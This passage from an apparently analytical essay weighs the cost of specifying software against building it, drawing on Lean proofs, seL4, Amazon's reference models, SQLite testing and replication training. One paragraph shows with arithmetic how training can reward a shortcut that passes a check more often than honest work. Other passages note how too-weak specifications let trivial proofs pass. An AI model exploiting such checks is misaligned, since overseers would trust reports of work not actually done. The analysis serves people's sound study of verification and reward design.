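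Christiano answered that under such a penalty nobody would write papers either. For delegating work to AI, he thought a meaningful probability of catching fraud was enough. On security, he agreed that proving arbitrary software safe is much harder than writing safe software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But confirming a flaw is usually easy once somebody points to it, so AI systems could do the searching and people would need to judge only the specific flaws those systems reported. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that was hard to confirm even after someone had claimed it was there.

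Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so their absence proved little. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately confusing C code, and at juries. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a correct criticism of an argument. Christiano replied that one can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how common they are. With software, a critic can also end the argument by carrying out the attack. Christiano had looked at some results from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

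Christiano has the stronger argument on that last point, at least for software, where a failing input or a working attack is the short evidence that the definition of NP requires. But confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none remain. Another participant raised this objection after Christiano had left the discussion, and he didn't answer it. If a team of AI critics finds nothing wrong with a program, how much that should reassure the customer depends on how good the critics are. Wentworth's point about "all inputs" therefore still holds wherever a single missed flaw is intolerable.

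Applying the standard of a meaningful probability to training also takes some arithmetic. Suppose a dishonest shortcut passes the check 70 percent of the time, and an answer scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If honest attempts succeed 95 percent of the time, they score higher on average and training favours honesty. If the task is hard and honest attempts succeed only 5 percent of the time, the shortcut's average score is 14 times as high. The trainer could fix this by scoring each caught shortcut −3, which lowers the shortcut's average to 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, below the 0.05 for honest work. That only works if the check can tell a caught shortcut from an honest failure. Training can favour the shortcut without anyone intending to deceive, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores highest.

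One participant offered a cleaner example than halting. Anybody can multiply two large primes, but confirming that a given number is the product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it, which is very hard for large numbers. The check is quick, though, if the person who made the number also supplies the factors. Much of the difficulty in Wentworth's examples comes from a producer who delivers the work without the reasons for thinking it correct, which mathematicians have always asked for.

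### A theorem statement as a specification

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. A statement in Lean works as a specification, and any proof the checker accepts meets it. The statement may cover infinitely many numbers, but the proof is finite, so the checker doesn't have to try each number.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Anthropic's model Claude. It has about 17 million lines. The statement it proves comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, and takes up two lines, as Sutherland (2026) shows in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In ordinary notation it reads:

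for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran several independent checkers on the release. One accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, while the file with the statements and the definitions they depend on is 0.35 gigabytes and also covers four related theorems.

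Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts only 24 lines that people need to read, including the four related theorems and the list of axioms, the basic assumptions that the proof may use. The proof itself doesn't have to be 17 million lines long. Five days later, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines, which is still some 3,000 times as long as the part people have to read.

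Nobody had to understand the proof to accept it, either. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* provides a 265-page draft guide, which he wrote with AI help and which still relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities had already declared full confidence in the result a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is the strongest evidence against the premise about the cost of specifying behaviour, because a one-page specification was enough to judge a proof that mathematicians had failed to produce for more than 150 years.

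Checking the statement did take care, and some of that work was years old. The statement excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on because zeta is zero at all of those numbers, which would otherwise make the statement false. It also excludes 1, where zeta has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the construction by Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, happens to give zeta a value of about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version of the statement didn't exclude 1, and two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If that value had been 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. Because it isn't 0, excluding 1 makes no difference, and Lean can prove that the two versions are equivalent.

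Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, has a similar example. In a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake like this makes the statement too strong, so no proof of it can exist. A trainer who rewarded proofs would see only failures and might look for the cause. If the trainer also rewarded disproofs, a model could earn the reward with a one-line disproof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a model can prove it easily and the checker will accept the proof with no sign of a problem.

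The Riemann statement is short because Mathlib already defines zeta, and experts had gone over the definition. Where a library lacks the definitions, a statement can be much longer. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the theorem could be proved. That is real evidence against some errors, since leaving a group out of the catalogue would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much. Problems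 for the Lean leaderboard for AI-written proofs are meant to be hard but easier to state, mostly using existing definitions plus perhaps a page of setup.

A valid proof can also prove something other than the advertised result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those 290 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis raised the same issue. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one it announced, and that Anthropic relied on AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one.

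VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, is another case. Claude's proof came with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, and OpenAI's with about 440,000. As 新智元 points out, Lean can confirm every step of such a proof but can't check whether the formal theorem is the one in the paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, people other than the prover had written the statement before the proof existed, so two independent programs could confirm that the theorem Alpöge's files prove matches Mathlib's version. When the same system writes both the statement and the proof, people have to read the statement with much more suspicion.

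The same method works for programs. A model can submit a sorting function together with a proof that it meets the two sorting clauses, order and permutation, for every list. Those clauses serve the same purpose as the two lines about zeta, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only has to check the proof it is given. A model would never earn a reward for a program that uses n² + n + 41 to print only primes, however many tests the program passed, because no valid proof exists. Sorting and primes have long-settled mathematical definitions, but most software deals with things like guest lists, payments and private messages, for which there is no equivalent of Mathlib. A team that wants to prove something about them may first have to write its own 10,000 lines of definitions.

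## What formal specifications have cost

A few teams have written formal specifications of real systems and published how large they were or how long they took. We can use these records to test the cost premise if we separate three kinds of work: writing the specification, building the system, and proving that the system meets the specification. The premise compares only the first two. When people call formal verification too expensive, they often mean the proof, but a trainer may never have to write one. If a reward requires a proof along with the program, as in the sorting example at the end of the previous section, the model has to produce both.

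### The seL4 kernel

The most detailed record concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team in Australia finished verifying in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one mistake in it can damage everything else on the machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, report the size and effort of each part of the work:

| Work | Size | Effort |
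|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Design and Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | 24 person-months |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proof that the prototype meets the abstract specification | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Proof that the C code matches the prototype | 55,000 lines | 3 person-years |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | | 9 person-years |

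The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does but not how. The developers worked out those details in a prototype written in Haskell, a language that is easier to reason about than C, and then translated the prototype into fast C by hand. Klein and colleagues also use the prototype as a second, much more detailed specification.

Designing, specifying and coding the kernel took about 30 person-months, of which the abstract specification took 4, the prototype 24 and the final code 2. If the prototype counts as part of building the kernel, specifying took 4 months and building took 26, which is strong evidence against the premise that specifying takes as much work as building. If the prototype counts as a specification, specifying took 28 months and coding took 2, which fits Spolsky's claim that a complete specification is no easier to write than the program. For training,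 the relevant comparison is 4 months against 26, because a reward only has to judge kernels and the abstract specification is enough for that.

Four months is probably too low, though. The verification team wrote the abstract specification after the developers had designed a limited first kernel in Haskell, so some of the work of deciding what the kernel should do is in the other 24 months. Proving that the prototype met the abstract specification also led to about 300 changes in that specification and 200 in the detailed one. Roughly half of these changes related to bugs in the design or the algorithms, such as a missing check on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. If half of the 300 changes each fixed a bug, the abstract specification had about one bug every 33 lines.

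Finding those bugs took part of the eight person-years in the fourth row of the table. It can't have taken most of them, because 80 percent went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, if a list links forwards from A to B, it must also link back from B to A. So a correct specification took more than four months, but we can't tell from these records how much more.

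The abstract specification is also deliberately incomplete. When several programs are waiting for the processor, it allows the kernel to run any of them or stay idle. The prototype runs the waiting program with the highest priority, and programs of equal priority take turns. A kernel that always stayed idle would satisfy this part of the abstract specification, but waiting programs would never run. The gap did no harm because nobody on the team would have built such a kernel.

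The choices that the specification left open became a problem later, when the team wanted to prove that one program can't learn another's secrets. An open choice can leak information if the kernel bases it on something secret, so the team had to remove every open choice that users could observe. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put this work at 18.5 person-months, more than four times as long as the original specification took. That figure includes repairing the old proofs, so it overstates the effort of specification alone. Still, it suggests that the last details of a complete specification can take more work than everything before them. Even the revised specification doesn't cover how long operations take, which users can observe and attackers can exploit.

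According to the seL4 project's own page about its proofs, more than 15 years of testing and use have turned up no functional defects in the verified code. People have found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, and small ones in the start-up code and in the team's assumptions about compilers and hardware. This record shows that the proof works, but it is weaker evidence that the specification is right, because code that correctly implements an unwanted rule has no defect by this standard. For that reason, the developers still test verified code to confirm that the specification describes the kernel they intended.

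For seL4, the proof was a far bigger obstacle than the specification, although one of the LessWrong comments quoted earlier said that nobody uses formal verification basically because specifications take so much work to write. Excluding work on reusable tools, the proof took 11 person-years, 33 times as long as the abstract specification. Klein and colleagues thought that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need six person-years for the proof and eight in total, about twice what a standard tool for estimating effort predicts for building such a kernel without a proof.

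### Does a bigger program need a bigger specification?

The kernel's specification took much less time to write than the kernel, but at 4,900 lines it is more than half as long as the C code. If specifications grow along with programs, a large system will need a large specification.

Wilson (2013), in *Formal Specifications Better Than Function Points for Code Sizing*, reviews a study of seL4 that compared the length of formal specifications with the length of code. For each function that other programs can call, Mark Staples and colleagues counted the lines in the relevant parts of the specification and the source code. They also estimated the function's size from the user manual with function points, a standard measure of how much a piece of software does for its users. Specification length correlated strongly with code length, but function points predicted neither.

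This correlation supports the idea behind the cost premise, since complicated code tended to have a complicated specification. But it can't show that the two take the same effort to write, because it would be just as strong if every specification were a tenth as long as its code, or ten times as long. Staples and colleagues also measured lines rather than hours, in a single system whose specification and code had developed together.

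Figures for other systems appear in microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a blog post by Gernot Heiser, who worked on seL4. CertiKOS is another kernel, SeKVM is the core of a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, and Ironclad is a set of secure applications. Sizes are in thousands of lines, and the last column follows from them:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Specification as a share of code |
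|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 58% |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 22% |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 45% |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 50% |

Heiser also includes two unnamed systems. One has a specification half as long as its code. The other has a specification slightly longer than its code, which is only about 500 lines.

Measured by size, the cost premise is exaggerated, but usually only by a factor of two to five. Heiser himself argues that such ratios mean little. For example, completing a partial specification of sorting lengthens both the specification and the proof but leaves the function unchanged. A specification with a low share in the last column may therefore be either elegant or undemanding.

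He also cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. A specification twice as long would then need about four times as much proof. If that holds in training, a trainer who asks for a more complete specification adds much more to the model's work than to their own.

### Amazon's reference models

A specification can be far shorter if it leaves things out. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon checks ShardStore, a program that keeps customers' data on disk for the company's S3 storage service. ShardStore had 44,048 lines of code, and its specification, a set of reference models, had 450, about 1 percent as many.

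A reference model here is a small program that accepts the same commands as a part of ShardStore and gives the answers that part should give. For example, ShardStore uses an elaborate tree, spread across the disk, to record where each piece of data is, while the model uses a hash table, a simple structure that most programming languages provide. Much of ShardStore's code is there to make the storage fast and able to survive a power cut, and the model needs neither property.

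To compare the two, a test program generates a random series of commands, such as storing an item, reading it back and restarting the machine. It runs each command on both ShardStore and the model, and reports any difference in the results. Amazon ran tens of millions of these series before every release. When a series fails, the program tries to shorten it. It reduced one failing series from 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations and one crash. Further checks cover what a crash may erase and what happens when several operations overlap.

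These methods stopped 16 problems from reaching customers. One would have caused data loss only if a crash wiped one of two neighbouring disk pages and a random identifier contained two particular bytes in the wrong place. A person writing tests by hand would be unlikely to think of that combination.

The 1 percent figure is the strongest evidence so far against the cost premise, but it leaves out much of the work. The code that runs the comparisons adds 8,422 lines, which brings the total to 20 percent of ShardStore's length. Two specialists worked on the models and checks full time for nine months, and another joined them for three, so the initial effort was about 21 person-months. The ShardStore engineers, who had no background in formal methods, then took over most of the upkeep. Two of the 16 problems were errors in the 450 lines of reference models themselves.

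The models are also deliberately incomplete. They don't cover speed or running out of disk space, and no check combines crashes with overlapping operations. At least one bug got past the checks because every test used a cache so large that the faulty code never ran. An engineer found the bug by reading the code. Amazon also kept 19,540 lines of ordinary tests.

ShardStore is evidence against the completeness premise, because its specification was very incomplete and still worth having, at least for engineers who were already trying to store the data correctly and had other ways to catch mistakes. It doesn't show that a complete specification takes little work. Bornholt and colleagues considered full verification impractical for a system that was so large and changed so often.

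### Systems that nobody can specify

Kernels and storage systems may be unusually easy to specify. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that applies formal methods for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that most systems have no coherent specification to write down.

Dodds writes that verifying a system that has a good specification is "not difficult, merely expensive". He imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it delivers a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and its specification is roughly that the translation must do what the source code does. Researchers have already verified a smaller compiler, so the job is possible with enough money and mathematicians. If the aliens ask for a verified web browser instead, humanity is in trouble, because nobody can define formally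 what a browser is.

Dodds argues that compilers, kernels and cryptographic libraries suit formal specification because they have a clear boundary, users agree on what the software should do, and that behaviour changes slowly. Other systems come with many informal specifications that contradict one another. When Dodds asks clients for a specification, they may give him two slides or 7,000 pages of prose. If he finds that the system does something else, they may tell him it doesn't matter, or that they changed it six months ago.

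Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format in a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and designed a new language for the purpose. According to Dodds, the resulting specification neither matches what real PDF readers do nor settles what they should do. PDF ought to be one of the easier formats to specify, because it has a maintained standard, a huge number of example files and many programs that read it.

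Files that break the standard cause the trouble. Users blame the reader software when a document won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Dodds says that for most files in a large collection, nobody can tell whether they should count as good or bad.

If he is right, the cost premise understates the difficulty of specifying such systems, since no amount of work would produce a complete specification. But programmers have built many PDF readers without one, and billions of documents open without trouble. The prose standard, example files and users' complaints were evidently enough. That counts against the completeness premise, at least where the builders are people who can tell what a damaged document was supposed to look like.

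PDF may also be a harder case than a trainer would face. No specification exists that all PDF readers would agree on, but a company that wanted one new reader could decide for itself what the reader should do with each kind of faulty file. It would have to make many of these decisions, and few would follow from a general rule. A complete specification for that part of the reader might well take as much work as the code, because both would mostly be the same long list of special cases.

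Dodds expects AI to make proofs cheap. He predicts that people will then quickly verify every compiler and kernel, and get stuck.

### How far AI has cut the cost of proof

In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, a paper on using language models to prove theorems about seL4, reported that proof still dominated the cost of verification projects. In April, *PROMISE* described existing methods as "far from scaling to large verification developments".

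In July, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimated what it would cost to have a model prove seL4 correct. The proof breaks down into roughly 70,000 to 140,000 goals. One existing system had reported an average cost of $12.60 per benchmark problem, and at that rate the fees for using the model would be $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The seL4 team's cost figures imply about $1.5 million for its 11 person-years, so on this estimate a model would have saved little or nothing.

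Two months later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) reported a much lower figure for a different kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they report verifying xv6, a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching, with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and its developers did not design it for verification. The proof and the framework it relies on took 102 days from the first idea. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, of which AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including some rented servers.

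Even if both researchers had done nothing else for 102 days, they would have spent under seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the seL4 proof and its tools. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on proof libraries and a formal description of the processor that didn't exist in 2009. The price of a flat subscription may also understate what the computing cost. But their proof covers machine instructions, several processors running at once and power failures at any moment, which the original seL4 proof did not.

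Costs are still falling. In October, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) presented a system that assigns each part of a proof to the agent that seems likely to finish it most cheaply. The system solved every problem in two of five benchmarks and cost up to 30.9 percent less than the strongest alternative.

Keeping a proof up to date has also become easier. When the seL4 team changed how programs reply to each other's messages, the change affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. Most of these updates only shifted memory addresses, so they were much simpler than the seL4 change. The slowest, which required a change to the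 specification, took 12.2 hours.

The two researchers still had to type 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in all. Most were short requests to prove some function, and the long ones mainly told the agents which concepts to use. When the agents specified the file system, for example, they described everything in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to work with. Once the researchers made them introduce the ideas of a file, a directory and a tree of directories, the agents could finish the proofs. In three cases the researchers needed three attempts to find a workable formulation, because they hadn't fully understood the problem when they set the task.

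People didn't have to read most of what the agents wrote. The specifications of individual functions come to 85,030 lines, nearly 13 times the length of the kernel, but these are only steps towards the final theorem. If one of them conflicts with another part of the system, the proof of the final theorem fails. People do have to read the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, which come to 4,627 lines, or 70 percent of the length of the kernel. Only 1,591 of those lines concern what the system should do. The rest describe the memory, the devices and the starting contents of the disk. The theorem also relies on more than 21,000 lines that describe the processor. These come from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V processor standard, and anyone verifying another program for these processors can reuse them.

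The 1,591 lines are a partial specification. They define what may appear on the screen when somebody types certain commands, but they don't require anything to appear, so a kernel that never displayed anything would satisfy the theorem. The 1.6 million lines of proof don't rule out this case, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can do so by starting the system and typing a command.

The bigger danger is a false sense of security. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to file away the notes on finished work, and it replied that one part wasn't finished. The theorem about surviving crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original factory contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about users' saved data. The checker had accepted the proof because it was valid. An agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't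 read in full.

Writing the specification also exposed a fault that a proof of the kernel's internal rules would have missed. In Unix, the command "kill" stops the process whose number the user gives. In xv6, "kill 0" marked an unused slot in the process table, so an unrelated process that started later would die at once. The researchers noticed the fault because an accurate specification of "kill" would have had to include this behaviour, and they decided that "kill 0" should do nothing.

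## Tests, and where their expected answers come from

Most of the code that models write in training has to pass tests rather than satisfy a formal specification. The cost premise matters for this kind of training only if writing good tests takes about as much work as writing the program. Every test needs an input and some way to judge the program's output. A computer can generate a million inputs in seconds, but judging the outputs may take far longer.

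### The oracle problem

Testers call the source of a test's expected answer an oracle. Anyone who can read can be the oracle for a function that removes repeated names from a guest list. But if a program predicts how a new bridge will sway in a storm, nobody can tell from the output whether the third decimal place is right.

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the difficulty in a 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if its oracle takes too much work to use. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer they didn't know. Others produce too much output for anyone to check. She also included programs whose testers are mistaken about what the program should do.

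*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, covers 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. By then researchers had spent nearly forty years on generating test inputs automatically, but none of that progress helps anyone judge the outputs. Of the publications, 562 rely on a formal specification or another existing source, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 look for obvious failures such as crashes. Only 56 deal with having no automatic oracle, although Barr and colleagues thought most testers in industry were in that position and had to check the program's behaviour by hand.

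### What random tests show

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction e of the inputs it will meet in use. A tester draws inputs at random from the same mix and checks each output. The program passes one test with probability 1 − e, and it passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ ≈ exp(−en)

If e is 0.001 and n is 3,000, this comes to about 0.05, so a program that is wrong once in a thousand uses has a one in twenty chance of passing all 3,000 tests. For any small error rate, the tester needs about 3/e tests to bring the chance down that far. The table applies this to a person who takes one minute to work out each expected answer and a computer that takes a thousandth of a second.

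| Error rate | Tests needed | Answers from a person | Answers from a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 50,000 hours | 50 minutes |

Fifty thousand hours is about 25 years of full-time work, which is more than most programs take to write. So whether the cost premise is true of tests depends largely on where the expected answers come from.

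One assumption behind the calculation is that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Attackers deliberately break this assumption by looking for the one input in a billion that does damage. The calculation can also overstate the value of random tests compared with tests chosen with a little thought. A function that handles every date correctly except 29 February, which is one day in 1,461, has a 13 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests on random dates, but a tester who remembers leap years can catch the bug with a single test. The calculation also assumes that earlier inputs don't affect later ones, so it doesn't cover a program that fails after running for a week.

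Another assumption is that the expected answers are right. If the person who writes them makes one mistake in a thousand, a suite of 3,000 tests has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. A perfect program would then fail at least one test, and it would get no reward if the reward requires passing every test.

The 5 percent is the chance that a faulty program passes, which is different from the chance that a program that passed is faulty. Suppose 1 percent of a model's attempts are right and the other 99 percent are each wrong on one input in a thousand. Of 10,000 attempts, all 100 right ones pass the 3,000 tests, and so do about 492 of the faulty ones, so only about 17 percent of the passing programs are fully right. For many purposes this hardly matters, since the others are right on 99.9 percent of inputs.

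### Three ways to get the answers

A person can write the expected answers or judge each output. Barr and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this effort. Testers can use fewer and shorter tests, with help from tools that delete unnecessary steps. Testers can also use inputs that are easier to understand. Random generators tend to fill text fields with gibberish, and when one research group generated strings that looked more like ordinary language, people judged the results faster and more accurately.

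A tool can also propose rules for a person to approve. Daikon, for example, runs a program many times and lists the conditions that held on every run, such as a balance never being negative. Some of these conditions are coincidences that more runs would have ruled out. Approving proposed rules takes much less work than writing them, but in one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules Daikon produced from a set of Java programs.

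A reference implementation, a program whose behaviour the tester takes as correct, can supply the answers instead. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates every difference. Writing a second full version would cost about as much as the first, as the cost premise predicts. Developers avoid that expense by leaving out whatever makes the real program fast, as Amazon did with its S3 reference models, or by using an existing program. The most common choice is the previous version of the same program. In regression testing, developers check after each change that everything they didn't mean to change still works as before.

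When the expected answers come from a reference implementation, any mistake in it becomes part of the specification. Comparing a program with its previous version can't reveal a mistake they share. Comparing independently written versions is better, but two teams that misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way will agree on the wrong answer.

The tester can also check outputs without knowing the expected answers. In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that every correct output must obey, and a tool tries random inputs to find one whose output breaks it. For the guest list, the output must contain every name in the input and no others, and no name may appear twice. These rules take a few lines, and a tool can apply them to a million lists. The tester still has to decide whether "Ann Lee" and "ann lee" are the same guest, because the rules need code that compares two names.

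Metamorphic testing compares several runs of the same program. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. Few people know e^0.3 to ten decimal places, but e^0.3 × e^−0.3 must equal 1. The tester can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3, multiply the results, and check whether the product differs from 1 by more than rounding error.

This check is weak on its own. A program that computes 2ˣ passes it for every number, and so does one that always prints 1. Both programs also obey the stronger rule that the result for a + b equals the result for a times the result for b. But if the tester adds one expected answer, e¹ ≈ 2.71828, that value and the stronger rule together determine the right output for every number a computer can represent, apart from rounding. The tester can still only try a sample of those numbers.

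Metamorphic rules are also useful for programs that are non-testable in Weyuker's sense. Nobody knows exactly which pages a search engine ought to find for "cats", but a search for "cats or dogs" should find at least as many. Researchers have used rules like this to test Google and Yahoo. The rules rarely specify all of a program's behaviour, and somebody has to think of them. Barr and colleagues think the method's biggest challenge is discovering the rules automatically.

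The least demanding property to test is that the program doesn't crash. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs, can check this for almost any program without any information about the program's purpose. It doesn't detect when a program runs without crashing but prints the wrong answer.

### SQLite

SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside many other programs, and its developers test it with all of these methods. They report that version 3.42.0 had about 155,800 lines of source code and 92 million lines of tests, or 590 times as many. If lines of code measured labour, the cost premise would be a huge understatement.

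Much of that bulk is probably stored data, however. One of the four main test systems runs 7.2 million queries, which take up 1.12 gigabytes, and checks that SQLite gives the same answers as PostgreSQL, MySQL, Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle. Other companies and volunteers had already built these databases, so nobody had to work out millions of answers by hand.

TH3, another of the systems, is a better guide to the work involved. It has 1,055,400 lines of C, nearly seven times as many as SQLite itself, and 50,362 distinct test cases. The developers run these cases with different settings to get about 2.4 million tests, and before a release they run about 248.5 million.

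TH3 achieves full branch coverage of the core code, meaning that wherever the compiled program can go one of two ways, the tests make it go each way at least once. The developers also check the tests by mutation testing. A script changes one branch instruction at a time, so that the program always or never takes that branch, and then checks whether any test fails. If none does, either the branch is unnecessary or the tests are too weak.

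Many of the other checks use properties, so a single rule covers thousands of situations that nobody has to write out. The developers run a whole test suite with the speed optimisations on and again with them off, and the answers must match. They simulate a power failure at successive points during a change to the database. After each failure, the change must be either complete or entirely absent, and the database must not be corrupt. Similarly, they make the first request for memory fail, then the second, and so on until an operation finishes without meeting a failure.

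Even this enormous suite has missed bugs. SQLite's developers had long concentrated on coverage when a much better kind of fuzzer appeared in 2014, and for a while fuzzers found many problems. Most violated conditions that the developers had written into the code as always true, but some were crashes, and in a few cases SQLite computed wrong results. The researcher Manuel Rigger has since found many more wrong answers, mostly in obscure cases. The developers estimate that their own fuzzer now tries about 500 million cases a day.

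People also work through a checklist of about 200 items before each release. The developers keep this step manual because they have sometimes noticed a problem while running a test that passed.

The premise that specifying behaviour takes a lot of work may well be true for SQLite. Its tests are larger than the program, and its developers call keeping them complete "laborious and time-consuming". But they also think full coverage is probably not worth the effort for a typical application. They do this work to remove the last rare faults from software that stores other people's data and has to withstand malicious input. A developer who can accept a few such faults can stop adding tests much earlier.

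### Replication training

A trainer can use existing software as a source of checks if a reference implementation can supply millions of answers. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of the start-up Mechanize, calls this replication training. Each task has a detailed specification and a reference implementation, and the model has to write a program that behaves exactly like the reference. The founders suggest starting with command-line tools for obscure encryption methods and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

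Barnett and colleagues propose this because they expect training to need far more tasks than anyone has prepared. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. Its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Barnett and colleagues consider a run with 1,000 times as many operations, comparable to what leading developers used to train models to predict text. At the same ratio of tasks to computing, that run would need enough tasks to occupy a person for about 6,000 years.

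They settle on roughly 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, since nobody knows how often future models will attempt each task. They compare this with the effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. (The six years for DeepSeek-R1 assume work around the clock. In working years of 2,000 hours, 6,000 such years would be about 26,000.)

In one sense, replication training confirms the cost premise. The check contains a complete working copy of the system, so building the check from scratch would take at least as much work as building the system. The trainer saves labour only because somebody has already written the reference for other reasons. The trainer needs neither a second encryption tool nor the guest-list function, so the method is worthwhile only if the skill transfers to other software.

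Barnett and colleagues admit that even with a reference, good, thorough tests are hard to write and take engineers a lot of work. The reference can provide the right output for any input, but somebody has to choose inputs that exercise every feature.

By May 2026, AI agents could do much of that work. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored each of 200 existing programs, tried varied inputs, and turned the behaviour it observed into tests. It measured which lines of the program its tests had run and wrote more tests to reach the others. A separate filter flagged weak tests, such as those that checked only whether the program reported success. The researchers threw out any test that the original program didn't pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass.

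The result was 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. For several programs, Yang and colleagues compared the new tests with the developers' own. The agent's tests ran 82 percent of the lines in jq, a data-processing tool, about the same as the developers' tests. In the PHP interpreter they ran 62 percent, and the developers' tests ran 65 percent. But running a line doesn't show that it is right in every case, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that any finite suite covers less than the full behaviour. They also warn that the share of tests a program passes isn't a reliable measure of how much of it works, because one failure can indicate a fundamental flaw.

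So the admission by Barnett and colleagues quickly became outdated for command-line programs. It probably still applies to games and websites, where the output is a moving picture or a page that responds to clicks, and "the same behaviour" is harder to define.

The essay's three authors have a commercial interest in its estimate. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* lists Mechanize among the companies that build training environments, and the essay ends by advertising jobs for engineers to work on them. Such a company benefits if developers believe they need 10,000 years' worth of tasks. This interest doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but the estimate extrapolates from one model by a factor of 1,000.

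### AI rebuilds of existing software

Several projects in 2026 show how far existing programs and tests can guide an AI system. Their results show whether these checks are good enough to get a working program, but not what replication training would teach, because the models had already finished training.

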